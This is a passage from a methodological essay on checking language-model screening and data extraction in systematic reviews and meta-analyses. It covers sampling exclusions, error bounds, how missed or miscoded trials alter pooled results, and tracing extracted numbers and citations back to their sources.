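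None of the 90 high-confidence rejections in the sample was relevant either, and the team accepted the rest unread. It calculated an upper bound of about 4% on the miss rate in this group. The group contained at most 2,283 records, so under that bound the team could have missed about 93 relevant papers. It had found 533 among its database records, so recall was probably at least 85%. That seems adequate for a review that was explicitly not meant to produce a complete bibliography. The same 4% bound would be much less reassuring in the migraine review, where 4% of the exclusions would be 400 studies.

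The first screening missed at least 37 papers, so its recall was at most 93%. The team later found those papers by running the model again and by reading an entire group of uncertain records. A random sample of 90 or 60 records would have been a poor way to find them.

*Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries* (Lee and Song, 2026) reviews how surgeons decide which patients with a common pelvic fracture need an operation. ChatGPT marked 304 of 420 records for exclusion based on their titles alone. The reviewer began with a targeted check, first confirming that a set of known key papers had all been kept, then rechecking, with AI assistance, the 27 excluded titles that combined words for this fracture with words for treatment or instability. The recheck found no mistakes.

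This is a sensible place to look for errors, and the check supports the conclusion that those 27 exclusions were correct. It provides no estimate for the other 277, because they had no chance of selection. The check would have missed an eligible paper whose title mentioned only "pelvic injuries". The key papers are probes, and they have the usual weakness of being papers that specialists already know.

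Eicher and da Silva compared two models' decisions with a person's on 60 papers, a set that had grown out of a ten-paper pilot. Both models rejected four of the 38 papers that the person had judged eligible. The researchers restored these papers, but the 60 were not a random sample, so the 10.5% miss rate can't be applied to the 957 papers that the models assessed.

While the orthopaedic review was under peer review, a second surgeon who did not know the original decisions read 30 randomly chosen exclusions mixed with five records that had gone forward. The surgeon agreed with all 20 exclusions made on title but would have kept two of the ten made on abstract, and both proved eligible. The first reviewer then rescreened the other 75 abstract-stage exclusions and found four more eligible reports. The review grew from 31 reports to 37, so the original screening had found at most 84% of the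 eligible reports.

The first reviewer had confirmed the exclusion of all six. That reviewer had accepted all 77 of ChatGPT's exclusions at the abstract stage, and it is impossible to tell whether this was automation bias or the reviewer's own reading of the criteria. Nothing in the record of human confirmation indicated a problem, but someone else found it by reading ten abstracts.

Ten abstracts were far too few to estimate the error rate. Two errors in ten is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 56%, and the rescreening found 6 in 77, or 8%. But two errors were enough to justify reading the rest. Finding no errors in a small sample, however, is a poor reason to stop checking. Lee and Song did not rescreen the title-stage exclusions because the second surgeon had disputed none of the 20 sampled. Finding no errors in 20 of about 300 exclusions is still consistent with as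 many as 40 eligible reports among the 300, more than the whole review contains.

### Sampling extracted data

According to the migraine review's note, a person checked 8 of the 80 studies and found no extraction errors. Each study supplies six numbers, so the person checked 48 of the 480. If these were independent draws, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the error rate of about 6%, or roughly 30 wrong numbers among the 480.

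Numbers from the same study are not independent, because extraction errors cluster. A model that reads the wrong table is likely to get several numbers in that study wrong, while a study with a clear table may have no errors at all. It is therefore safest to treat the sample as eight studies. Finding no errors in eight of the 80 studies is consistent with up to 23 of the others containing at least one error. If every number in those 23 studies were wrong, 138 of the 480 numbers (29%) would be wrong.

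Checking six numbers in each of eight studies probably provides less evidence than 48 independent checks but more than eight. To estimate the equivalent number of independent checks, statisticians divide the total by a design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of items checked in each study and ρ is the correlation between errors within a study. If ρ is 0, every number counts separately, and if ρ is 1, all six numbers from a study count as one. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3.5, so the 48 numbers provide about as much evidence as 14 independent ones. Checking one number in each of 48 studies would be more informative, but the person would have to open six times as many papers.

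Errors can also cluster by outcome. Suppose the review reports a disability score as well as migraine days, and the model reverses the direction of that score in every trial. A check of migraine days alone would miss this error, however large the sample. The sample therefore needs to include every outcome the team intends to pool.

Some kinds of paper are also more prone to errors. If ten of the 80 trials report standard errors and the model records them as standard deviations, a random sample of eight trials will include none of the ten about a third of the time. Stratifying is worthwhile here because the team can sort the trials by how they report their results and check a few of each kind. The check should also start from the papers rather than the completed form, since a sample of the form's entries cannot include a result that the model never extracted.

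As far as the sources here show, no one has yet published a random audit of machine-extracted trial data with an error rate adjusted for clustering. Eicher and da Silva had a person review extracted items near the boundaries between categories, and they rightly say that agreement on such items is not an accuracy rate. The closest comparison is *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which tested answers based on the European Society of Cardiology's guidance. In a blind review, experts checked 100 of the 14,274 claims that an automated verifier had accepted.

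Five of the 100 sampled claims were wrong. After weighting, the error rate was 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), and that interval corresponds to between 95 and 963 wrong claims in the whole set. Two of the five gave the same wrong heart-rate threshold in different answers, 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Recurring errors like this make clustered samples less informative than their size suggests.

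The experts also found errors in 3 of 11 claims that automated judges had disputed (27.3%), but in only 2 of 89 claims chosen at random (2.2%). Disputed claims are therefore a good place for people to look first. However, the weighted rate implies that they made up only about 4% of the total, so a team that read only those claims would probably miss roughly two-thirds of the errors.

### Trials that the search never found

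Every method in this section samples from records that the search retrieved. If the migraine team's queries missed 20 eligible trials, the team could read all 10,000 exclusions without finding any of those trials. This matters more if a language model wrote the queries, because such searches have missed many studies.

The 2026 audits show how large this gap can be. Mughal and Bilal included 54 studies from their database search, then found another 29 by following references and citations. Over a third of the final 83 studies therefore came from outside the records the model had screened, though some of the 29 may have appeared after the original search. Neither the 99.1% nor the corrected 92% applies to those 29 studies. Li, Varquez and colleagues added 47 papers in the same way. They were looking particularly for older work, because researchers before 2000 often used different words for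 heat from cities.

The wording of their search also greatly affected what it found. A first query with eight groups of terms missed 2,425 records that a broader version retrieved. About 80% of these were irrelevant, so several hundred might have mattered. Reviewers can also fail to obtain full papers. Eicher and da Silva could not get 527 of the 1,484 they wanted to read, and no check of the models' decisions can determine how many of those were eligible.

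A team can test its search with probe studies, provided it did not use them to choose the search terms. It can also follow citations to look for studies the search missed. Lee and Song screened 297 extra records, nearly all from reference lists and citations, and none was eligible. This is better evidence about their search than any number of rechecked exclusions, although they did not repeat the citation searches for the six reports they added later.

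## How many errors it takes to change a conclusion

If a person reads 1,000 of the migraine review's exclusions and finds nothing eligible, the machine could still have missed 28 studies. Missing them would matter if it were a material error, meaning one large enough to change the review's conclusion or a decision based on it.

A conclusion can change in several ways. The effect can switch direction, from benefit to harm, become larger or smaller, or gain or lose statistical significance. The certainty rating can fall, or a guideline panel can make a different recommendation. One error may cause only one of these changes, so a team has to specify which change it is worried about before it can say how many errors it can tolerate.

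### One pooled estimate, with and without the missed trials

In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, each trial has an effect y, a standard error SE and a weight w = 1/SE². Then

pooled effect = (sum of w × y) / (sum of w)

standard error of the pooled effect = 1 / √(sum of w)

Suppose a review pools trials of a drug for preventing relapses. It measures the effect as a log odds ratio, where 0 means no effect and negative values mean lower odds of relapse with the drug. The pooled effect is −0.20 (an odds ratio of 0.82), with a standard error of 0.08. Dividing the effect by its standard error gives z = −2.50, which is significant at the 5% level because it is below −1.96. The trials' total weight is 1/0.08², or 156.25.

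The screener missed a trial with an effect of +0.10 and a standard error of 0.20, so its weight is 25. Adding it gives

(156.25 × −0.20 + 25 × 0.10) / (156.25 + 25) = −0.159

and z is now −2.14. A second identical trial moves the pooled effect to −0.127 and z to −1.83, which is no longer significant. If the two missed trials had instead found an effect of −0.20, the pooled effect would have stayed the same and z would have reached −2.87. Missing those trials would have made the evidence look weaker than it was.

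The table shows how many missed trials of this size it would take to change the result.

| Effect in each missed trial | Trials needed to lose significance | Trials needed to reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | 1 | 7 |
| +0.10 | 2 | 13 |
| 0 | 4 | No number is enough |
| −0.10 or lower | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A recommendation can change before any of this happens. Suppose 20 in 100 untreated patients relapse, and a panel will recommend the drug only if it prevents at least 2.5 relapses per 100 patients. The original estimate works out to 3.0 prevented relapses. Adding the first missed trial with an effect of +0.10 lowers that to 2.4, so the panel would decide against the drug even though its benefit is still statistically significant.

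Many reviews use a random-effects model, which adds an estimate of the true variation between trials to each trial's variance. This makes the trials' weights more equal, so a missed small trial gets more weight than it does here.

### What happened when researchers removed trials

Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (*Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, 2018) repeated the searches of 60 Cochrane reviews in 14 shortened forms, such as searching a single database. They recalculated the meta-analyses that lost trials, and Cochrane authors judged whether the conclusions would change. If a loss of certainty counted as a change, between 8% and 27% of conclusions changed, depending on the search. About 2% were reversed when the search combined one database with another or with reference lists.

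*Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) recalculated one meta-analysis from each of 47 of these reviews. Depending on the search, the estimate was identical in 34% to 79% of them. It kept the same direction but gained or lost significance in 2% to 6%, switched direction in 4% to 9%, and could not be calculated in another 2% to 4%. The switches in direction were less serious than they may sound, because none of the reversed estimates was statistically significant and most had shown no clear effect before the switch either.

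*Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall et al., 2019), the largest simulation, covered 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses with a median of four studies each. Keeping only studies indexed in PubMed removed 11% of the studies. This restriction changed the odds ratio by at least 5%, or left no usable data, in 19% of the meta-analyses. Statistical significance changed, or no usable data remained, in only 6.5%. Keeping only the largest trial in each meta-analysis left significance unchanged in 81%, but changed the odds ratio by 30% or more in 34%. Checking only significance would therefore have made this second shortcut seem much safer than it was.

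Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, found four evaluations with 23 single screenings, which missed a median of 5% of eligible studies and at worst 58%. Researchers had rerun the meta-analyses for seven of these screenings. The findings changed substantially for three, all done by the same less experienced reviewer, who had missed 58%, 19% and 17% of the studies. The effect was negligible for the other four, in which experienced reviewers had missed at most 11%. Seven screenings are too few to set a safe limit between 11% and 17%, and the table above shows why no general limit can exist.

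A later study from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care is more reassuring. In *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues (2023) examined 33 single-reviewer screenings for real assessments of treatments and tests. The screeners missed 29 studies, but trial registries, reference lists and other sources would have supplied 24 of them. For the other five, the researchers checked whether any outcome gained or lost significance without the missed study, and then whether that would change the assessment's conclusion. No conclusion would have changed. This result depends largely on the additional sources, so it does not extend to a machine-run review that relies on database records alone.

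Whether missed studies change a conclusion also depends on the topic. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* tested both shortcuts together in three case studies and missed between 0% and 67% of the relevant studies. The original authors would have kept their conclusions on the cancer topics, sometimes with less certainty. On the public health topic, two of the three shortened reviews no longer had enough evidence to support any conclusion.

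### Misses that share a feature

Losing trials at random makes a pooled estimate less precise but does not push it in any particular direction on average. The error in the estimate is

share of the weight lost × (average effect in the kept trials − average effect in the lost trials)

If the losses are random, the bracket averages out to zero. If the machine tends to miss one kind of trial, it may not.

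Suppose there are 20 equally weighted trials, each with a standard error of 0.316. Fifteen found an effect of −0.20 and five found +0.10, so the pooled effect is −0.125, with z = −1.77. Two screeners each miss four trials, so both have 80% recall. The first misses four at random, which leaves the pooled effect at −0.125 on average, with z at about −1.58. The second misses four of the five unfavourable trials, which moves the pooled effect to −0.181, with z = −2.29, and the review reports a significant benefit that the full evidence does not support.

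Some evidence suggests that the studies missed in screening share features. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* found that single reviewers would have missed 9% of eligible studies across a large collection of reviews, and that they were more likely to wrongly exclude a study because of its diagnosis, exposure or outcome. A language model may apply the same misreading to every record. For example, if it rejects abstracts that mention the outcome only in passing, the studies it misses may mostly be ones with null results, which authors often give less space. It could also miss trials in one language, or older trials that use another name for the disease.

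The worst case in Ewald and colleagues' data was a meta-analysis of patients who withdrew because of side effects. None of the shortened searches could find two of its five trials, which were unpublished data from the drug's manufacturer. Those two trials carried 82.5% of the weight, and leaving them out changed the odds ratio by a factor of up to 2.39.

Marshall and colleagues found no consistent bias from their shortcuts. Studies missing from PubMed were also weaker, with 65% at high or unclear risk of bias from randomisation, compared with 49% of those in PubMed, so leaving them out might even improve an estimate. But an average bias near zero across thousands of reviews is compatible with serious bias in some of them. The shortcuts also removed studies by database, date or size, so the experiments probably understate the danger from a screener that is more likely to miss trials with certain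 results.

### Wrong numbers in the right trials

In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) checked the data for 10,386 trials in 201 published reviews of treatment harms against the original sources. They could not reproduce the data for 17% of the trials, and two-thirds of the reviews' 829 meta-analyses contained at least one such trial. According to most of the reviews, two people had extracted the data.

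Xu and colleagues were able to correct and recalculate 288 meta-analyses that contained errors. The direction of the effect changed in 10 (3.5%) and its significance in 19 (6.6%). The estimate moved by at least 20% in 37 (12.8%) and by at least 50% in 13 (4.5%). These rates would be lower for meta-analyses in general, since not all contain errors. With the 275 error-free meta-analyses included, significance changed in 19 of 563 (3.4%). This still omits the 266 in which unclear definitions made it impossible to know the right number.

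Their examples show that these changes can occur separately. Correcting one meta-analysis increased the apparent harm, raising the odds ratio from 1.21 to 3.24, but the result was statistically significant both before and after. In another, the odds ratio went from 0.92 to 1.11, which changed the apparent effect from benefit to harm, but neither result was significant. A third meta-analysis had reported a significant odds ratio of 3.82, which fell to 0.93 after correction.

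Researchers have only recently begun to trace how language models' errors affect results. otto-SR's reproduction of Cochrane reviews changed the significance of three pooled results, but people had checked its data and it had also added studies. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) tests the effect of errors more directly. Six models extracted data on growing crops together, and the researchers refitted the regression from an existing meta-analysis to each model's data to judge the errors by their effect on the original findings.

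*MetaRigor* (2026), which describes a competing system, reports an error that a general-purpose software agent made with a stroke trial called SELECT2. The agent was supposed to record deaths within 90 days (68 of 177 treated patients and 71 of 171 others) but recorded deaths in hospital instead (42 of 178 and 44 of 174). The error hardly changes the odds ratio, from 0.88 to 0.91, but it reduces the difference in deaths from 3.1 to 1.7 per 100 patients, which could matter a great deal to a panel weighing the absolute benefit.

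In another trial, Lin and Yeh's meta-pipe recorded 58 events instead of 36. Such mistakes may cause no visible problem in the analysis. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), language models prepared survey data for simple regressions. Regressions on the best model's data reproduced every correct coefficient. The worst model's code ran without warnings and its data looked sensible, but one estimated difference in income was +£10.60 instead of −£38.64.

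### Reversed signs, swapped groups and mislabelled standard errors

Reversing the sign of a trial's effect weakens the pooled result more than omitting the trial does. Suppose one of the relapse trials has an effect of −0.20 and 16% of the weight. Without that trial, the pooled effect is still −0.20 and z is −2.29. With its sign reversed, the pooled effect is −0.136 and z is −1.70, so a single error makes the result non-significant.

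Swapping the two groups' results has the same effect as reversing the sign. Swapping only the group sizes may change almost nothing, as in a trial that Xu and colleagues describe, where a review reversed group sizes of 53 and 55 patients. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) identifies reversed roles and numbers attached to the wrong finding as typical failures of language models. A second model may miss these errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers swapped rows and the entries of two columns in a completed extraction table, then had a model check it. The model approved all 40 wrong entries and cited page numbers for them.

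Recording a standard error as a standard deviation gives a trial far too much weight. In a hypothetical example, ten migraine trials each have 100 patients per group and a standard deviation of 4.0 days. Nine found 1.4 fewer migraine days and one found no difference, so the pooled effect is 1.26 fewer days. If someone enters 0.4, the standard error of the trial that found no difference, as its standard deviation, that trial's weight rises a hundredfold and its share of the total weight goes from 10% to 92%. The pooled effect falls to 0.12 days (95% interval 0.01 to 0.22), which is still statistically significant but too small for any patient to notice.

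A random-effects model limits this damage. With the widely used DerSimonian–Laird method, the same mistake gives 1.21 days, which is close to the right answer, although the interval of 0.6 to 1.8 is much too wide. But the model does not help when trials use different scales and the team divides each effect by its standard deviation to make the results comparable. The mistake then turns an effect of 0.35 standard deviations into 3.5.

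### What the fragility index counts

*Fragility Index of Recently Published Meta-Analyses in Pediatric Urology* defines the fragility index as the smallest number of patients whose outcome would have to change for a meta-analysis to gain or lose statistical significance. Walsh and colleagues introduced the index for single trials in 2014, and Atal and colleagues later adapted it to meta-analyses. *Meta-analyses in paediatric surgery are often fragile* applied it to a decade of work in that specialty and found that fragility was common.

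To calculate a meta-analysis's fragility index, the analyst tries every possible change to one patient's outcome, keeps the change that moves the confidence interval furthest towards no effect, and repeats this until the result is no longer significant. *Functional Benefit and Safety of Adjunctive Intra-Arterial Thrombolysis After Successful Endovascular Thrombectomy*, a stroke meta-analysis, adds a wider search for its non-significant result on deaths, because choosing the change with the largest effect each time does not always find the smallest number of changes needed. It also looks for changes in both directions, since a finding of "no significant difference" can be fragile too.

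The index counts patients whose outcomes change, not extraction errors, and one error can change many outcomes. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a review recorded 482 patients with heart failure where the trial had reported 68, apparently because the reviewers copied the number who stopped treatment. That single error changed the recorded outcomes of 414 patients. The index also covers only statistical significance, and only outcomes that either happen or don't, so it cannot be used for the number of migraine days.

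### Checking the most influential numbers first

A better approach is to find the numbers that could change the conclusion if they were wrong and have people check those against the papers. The team reruns the meta-analysis many times, each time removing one trial, reversing the sign of its effect, or treating its standard deviation as a standard error. People first check the trials for which any of these alterations changes the conclusion. Lin and Yeh's pipeline already removes each trial in turn and calculates its influence, but removal alone would miss the relapse trial above, which changes the conclusion only if its sign is wrong.

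The list depends on data that may be wrong. If someone mistakes a standard deviation of 4.0 for a standard error, the software converts it to a standard deviation of 40, and a large trial gets so little weight that it seems not worth checking. The team should therefore also check the trials with the most patients, whatever their calculated weight, and compare standard deviations across all trials, which takes a few minutes.

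For the numbers that nobody checks, the team can calculate how wrong they would have to be:

error needed = distance from the pooled effect to the threshold / share of the weight

The relapse review's result would no longer be statistically significant if its pooled effect moved from −0.20 to about −0.157, a change of 0.043. A trial with 16% of the weight would have to be wrong by 0.27 to cause this. A trial with 1% would have to be wrong by 4.3, which means an odds ratio about 75 times too small, so checkers don't need to search for an error there.

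If people check the trials that hold 70% of the weight, correct the errors they find, and the estimate stays the same, the remaining trials would have to be wrong by an average of 0.14 in the log odds ratio, all in the drug's favour, for the result to lose significance. To reverse its direction, they would have to be wrong by an average of 0.67, or roughly a factor of two in the odds ratio. These figures would be much more useful to readers than a note that someone checked eight of the 80 studies. The calculation assumes that the weights are right. This kind of check also cannot estimate the overall error rate, so checking a small random sample is still worthwhile.

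The team can treat missed trials the same way, by comparing the number that would change the result with the number its audit has not ruled out. If two missed trials could remove statistical significance and there may be 28, the team should not describe the result as secure.

### A rare harm with 20 events

This method works much less well for rare harms. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial of 100 people with two deaths in the treated group and one in the control group. If a reviewer records the two deaths as one, the risk ratio drops from 2 to 1.

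A meta-analysis with thousands of patients can be almost as sensitive. Suppose ten trials gave a drug to 5,000 people and a placebo to 5,000, with equal groups in each trial. Fifteen people on the drug had serious liver damage, compared with five on placebo, so the risk ratio is 3.0. If the drug made no difference, each of the 20 events would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If the extractor misses one event on the drug, the split becomes 14 to 5 and that probability rises to about 6%. The risk ratio only falls to 2.8, but the result is no longer significant at the usual 5% threshold, so the fragility index is 1.

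Ranking trials by influence also fails here. A trial recorded as having no events in either group adds nothing to the risk ratio, so removing it has no effect and it ranks last. But the zeros may mean only that the paper never mentioned liver damage. Reviewers had assumed zeros for unreported events in 12.5% of the trials whose data Xu and colleagues could not reproduce. The true figures might be three events in one group and none in the other, and they may appear only in a trial registry.

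For a rare harm, people should therefore check every event count, including every zero, against the paper and the registry. This is feasible here because the example has only 20 counts. Missed trials are harder to catch. A missed trial with four events on placebo and none on the drug would reduce the risk ratio to 1.7, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 31% of the time. Ruling out even one such trial would again mean reading 95% of the exclusions.

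## Tracing a pooled result back to its sources

Rare harms require checking every event count against the paper and the registry, which is much quicker if someone has recorded each count's provenance, the path from the reported figure back to the passage, table or dataset behind it. In a meta-analysis that path has many steps, and an error can enter at any of them.

### One trial's effect, traced to its source

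Suppose a reader wants to trace what one trial, with 100 patients in each group, contributed to the migraine review's estimate of 1.4 fewer days.

| Link | What the reader finds | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate | 1.4 fewer migraine days a month | Rerun the analysis |
| Analysis code | A weighted average of 80 effects | Run it on invented data with a known answer |
| Study effect | −1.5 days, standard error 0.56 | Redo the conversion |
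| Extracted numbers | −1.5, with limits of −2.6 and −0.4 | Compare them with the paper |
| Table cell or passage | The row for migraine days in weeks 9 to 12 | Read the row, column heading and footnotes |
| Report version | The journal article | Look for a preprint, a correction or a retraction |
| Trial registration | Migraine days in weeks 9 to 12 as the main outcome | Compare the planned outcomes with the published ones |
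| Participant data | One row per patient, if the trial's authors share them | Recalculate the effect |

The standard error of 0.56 appears nowhere in the paper. The paper gives only the difference between the groups and its 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. The extractor therefore calculates

standard error = (upper limit − lower limit) / (2 × 1.96) = (−0.4 + 2.6) / 3.92 = 0.56

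If the form asks for a standard deviation, dividing 0.56 by √(1/100 + 1/100) gives about 4.0 days.

A note that reads "0.56, page 7" would not help much, because 0.56 does not appear on page 7. The record needs the two limits, the formula and the confidence level. If the paper had reported a 90% interval, the correct divisor would have been 3.29 and the standard error 0.67. An extractor who copied both limits correctly but divided by 3.92, the divisor for a 95% interval, would have given the trial 42% too much weight.

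The report version matters because a preprint and the journal article that follows it may give different numbers. If the registration names weeks 9 to 12 but the paper reports an average over all 12 weeks, the extracted number may match the paper and still not be the result the review needs.

### Four questions about a quoted passage

Many extraction tools supply a quotation with each value, but this covers only one step in tracing a pooled result back to its sources. Whether the quotation justifies using the value depends on the answers to four questions.

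| Question | What a program can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quoted passage exist? | Search the paper's text for it | Looking at graphs and badly scanned pages |
| Does it support the value? | Redo the arithmetic and flag apparent mismatches | Settling which group, unit or footnote applies |
| Is it the right outcome and time point? | Compare labels with the protocol and registration | Deciding whether two differently worded measures are the same |
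| Is the report itself trustworthy? | Look up retractions and test for impossible numbers | Judging whether the trial could have happened as described |

A passage can pass some of these tests and fail others. "−1.5 (−2.6 to −0.4)" might be in the paper and match the form, but describe the first four weeks of treatment. It might also be the right result to extract, but from a trial that never took place. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which concerns health information from chatbots, also treats as separate questions whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It argues that displayed citations often show only whether the source exists, and not always reliably.

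Evidence from chatbots suggests that this gap is large. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions and examined 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

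A program did most of this checking. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier report on the framework, found that the program agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. That is good enough to compare models, but a review team using such a program could still expect a wrong verdict on perhaps one item in eight. The report also found that models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time.

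These rates probably overstate the problem for data extraction, where the model is given the trial report and does not have to find a source. But extraction is difficult in other ways, because the meaning of a value often depends on a column heading some distance away.

### Source checks in ReviewPilot

ReviewPilot's "verified" label means only that software found the quoted words in the paper. Xue and colleagues tested the system's extraction on 178 papers about models of disease outbreaks. They calculated a "verified-correct" rate, the share of values that fully matched the experts' answer and had at least one quotation that software could find in the paper.

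ReviewPilot's rate was 70% to 71% with three different language models, compared with 53% to 56% for the same models given a single simple prompt. The gap was under two percentage points on F1, which combines precision and recall and ignores quotations. Much of ReviewPilot's advantage therefore probably came from quotations that a checker could find, which is useful even if the values are hardly more accurate. The other 29% or so of ReviewPilot's values were wrong, incomplete or without a findable quotation, and the rate does not distinguish between these problems.

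One located quotation is enough to mark a field as verified, even if the field holds several values. The field for interventions had 17 possible values, so a paper might be listed under quarantine, vaccination and contact tracing when the only quotation located was about quarantine. ReviewPilot's F1 for this field was between 0.57 and 0.59, compared with 0.89 to 0.92 for whether the authors had shared their code. None of the five fields was an effect estimate, so the test does little to show how well the system would trace the numbers in a meta-analysis.

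Xue and colleagues also ran two complete reviews of research on language models, one in biomedicine and one on how people interact with computers. In the biomedical review, researchers compared the data extracted from eight papers with the sources, corrected three values and added two missing quotations. In the other, they checked 11 papers, corrected three values and added one quotation. Some corrections restored participant counts that the system had left out, and others removed labels that the papers did not support.

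The two reviews contained 1,341 and 752 studies, so nearly all the extracted data went unchecked. The researchers also selected the papers they checked from chosen groups, and they picked three of them because of a consistency check. Xue and colleagues rightly say that one cannot estimate the error rate for the whole collection from these counts.

### Wrong values and missing values

A larger test measured how well models extracted different types of data. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 the full reports of 58 trials from six published meta-analyses on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. They tried several kinds of prompt and compared the results with data that two trained people had checked. Precision is the share of extracted items that were correct, and recall is the share of available items that the models extracted.

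| Type of data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical results, such as means and standard deviations | 81% to 95% | 21% to 76% |
| Quality assessment, such as blinding | 86% to 95% | 70% to 78% |
| Study information, such as eligibility criteria | 75% to 93% | 52% to 84% |

Missing items accounted for 87.8% of all errors and incorrect values for 10.3%. Recall was lowest for statistical results, which matter most for a meta-analysis. Naming each review's outcomes of interest in the prompt raised Gemini's recall for these results from 45% to 76%. Gemini also did most of the scoring, a potential conflict of interest, though people who independently checked 900 of its verdicts agreed with about 96% of them.

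Another team found a different mix of errors in an open-source system it developed for a review of talking therapy for insomnia. The system received each paper's text, its tables as spreadsheets and its figures as images. On five new trials, OpenAI's o3 supplied a value for 93.5% of the items that people had extracted, but only 74.9% of the items were right, so nearly a fifth had a wrong value. Accuracy was 74% for numbers and 82% for text. These scores do not separate tables from graphs, and the true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because the human reviewers had obtained some reference data from the trials' authors.

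The insomnia system worked from a list of named variables, while some prompts in the larger test were generic. A model asked for a specific value may be more likely to enter the wrong number than to leave the number out.

The insomnia system's developers tried to reduce omissions by asking GPT-4o for four values at a time, then asking again about any it had reported as missing. On the insomnia trials, this led GPT-4o to fill in about 97% of the fields that people had left empty, and overall accuracy fell from 72% to 55%. On ten psoriasis trials with few missing values, the same method raised accuracy from 84% to 96%. Asking again therefore works when the data exist, but the team usually doesn't know whether they do.

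*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports much better results from a two-year programme in which experts oversaw the AI systems. Across 51,352 data points, median accuracy was 100% and median completeness was 92%. At 92% completeness, the migraine review would lack about 38 of its 480 numbers, but nearly every number on the form would trace correctly to its source.

Completeness was lower for studies with many subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. Missing data from studies with non-significant findings are the most worrying, because a reader could trace every number in such a review, find no errors and still get an exaggerated estimate.

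### Studies and outcomes that leave no link

Readers can use links to check what is in the review, but not to find what is missing, such as a 24-week result that the model never extracted. Trial registrations help with missing outcomes because they list what the researchers planned to measure and when. The migraine team could have a program build a grid with a row for each of the 80 trials and a column for each outcome and time point. A person would then search the paper and its supplements for any registered outcome that is missing from the form. The grid cannot help if a trial was never registered, or if its registration lists only "headache improvement".

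For missing studies, the nearest equivalent is a record of every exclusion with a reason. PRISMA, a widely used standard for reporting systematic reviews, calls for teams that use automation tools to report how many records a tool excluded and how many a person did. ReviewPilot also stores a one-sentence reason for each decision. This is an advantage of machine screening, since human teams rarely explain 10,000 exclusions individually. A specialist who knows of a relevant trial could look up why it was left out, or reread every exclusion with a doubtful reason.

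Reading 10,000 reasons in such a record would still take nearly 14 hours at five seconds each, without opening any abstracts. Quotations are also weak evidence for many exclusions. ReviewPilot prompts the model for an excerpt from the title or abstract, but no excerpt can directly prove "no placebo group", because the reason is that something is absent. The excerpt might be a genuine sentence about the drug, while the abstract mentions a placebo two lines later.

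ReviewPilot flags an exclusion for human review if its excerpt or stated rule does not match, but the record stays excluded unless someone intervenes. In each of the two complete reviews, the researchers inspected 22 screening decisions, which were not a random sample. They reinstated four records in the biomedicine review and three in the other.

The workflow also lists papers that the system sought but could not obtain. These made up 336 of the 1,705 biomedical records it kept, or about 20%. Listing them is more informative than silently omitting them, because a team can ask a library or the authors for the missing papers. Trials that the search never retrieved do not appear in any of the workflow's records.

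### Whether the stated reason produced the decision

A model may give a reason for an exclusion that is true but had little to do with its decision. Citations can have the same problem. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model relied on. A model can answer from what it learned in training, then attach a passage that happens to fit. The paper found that up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

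In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, left the original source in place, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

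The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained to find correct answers did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan also criticise the earlier work for lacking a control without planted words. In one variant of their own test, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited all of those passages before the change. The 57% figure may therefore be too high, although the problem is clearly real.

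An unfaithful citation for an extracted number may do little harm. If the quoted table contains the right standard deviation, it supports the value whatever the model relied on. Likewise, if an abstract describes a study in mice, the migraine team can exclude the study for that reason even if the model based its decision on something else.

Faithfulness matters when the team looks for patterns in the model's stated reasons. Suppose the model tends to reject trials whose abstracts report no benefit, but gives reasons such as "outcome unclear" or "wrong comparison". Sorting the exclusions by stated reason would not reveal this pattern. Neither citation study tested reasons for excluding records, so how often this happens in screening is unknown.

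The migraine team could run a similar experiment by taking abstracts that the model had excluded for having no placebo group, adding a sentence saying that half the patients received a placebo, and having the model screen them again. If the model still excluded most of them, and no other criterion ruled them out, the missing placebo group did not fully explain the original exclusions.

### Fabricated and retracted trials

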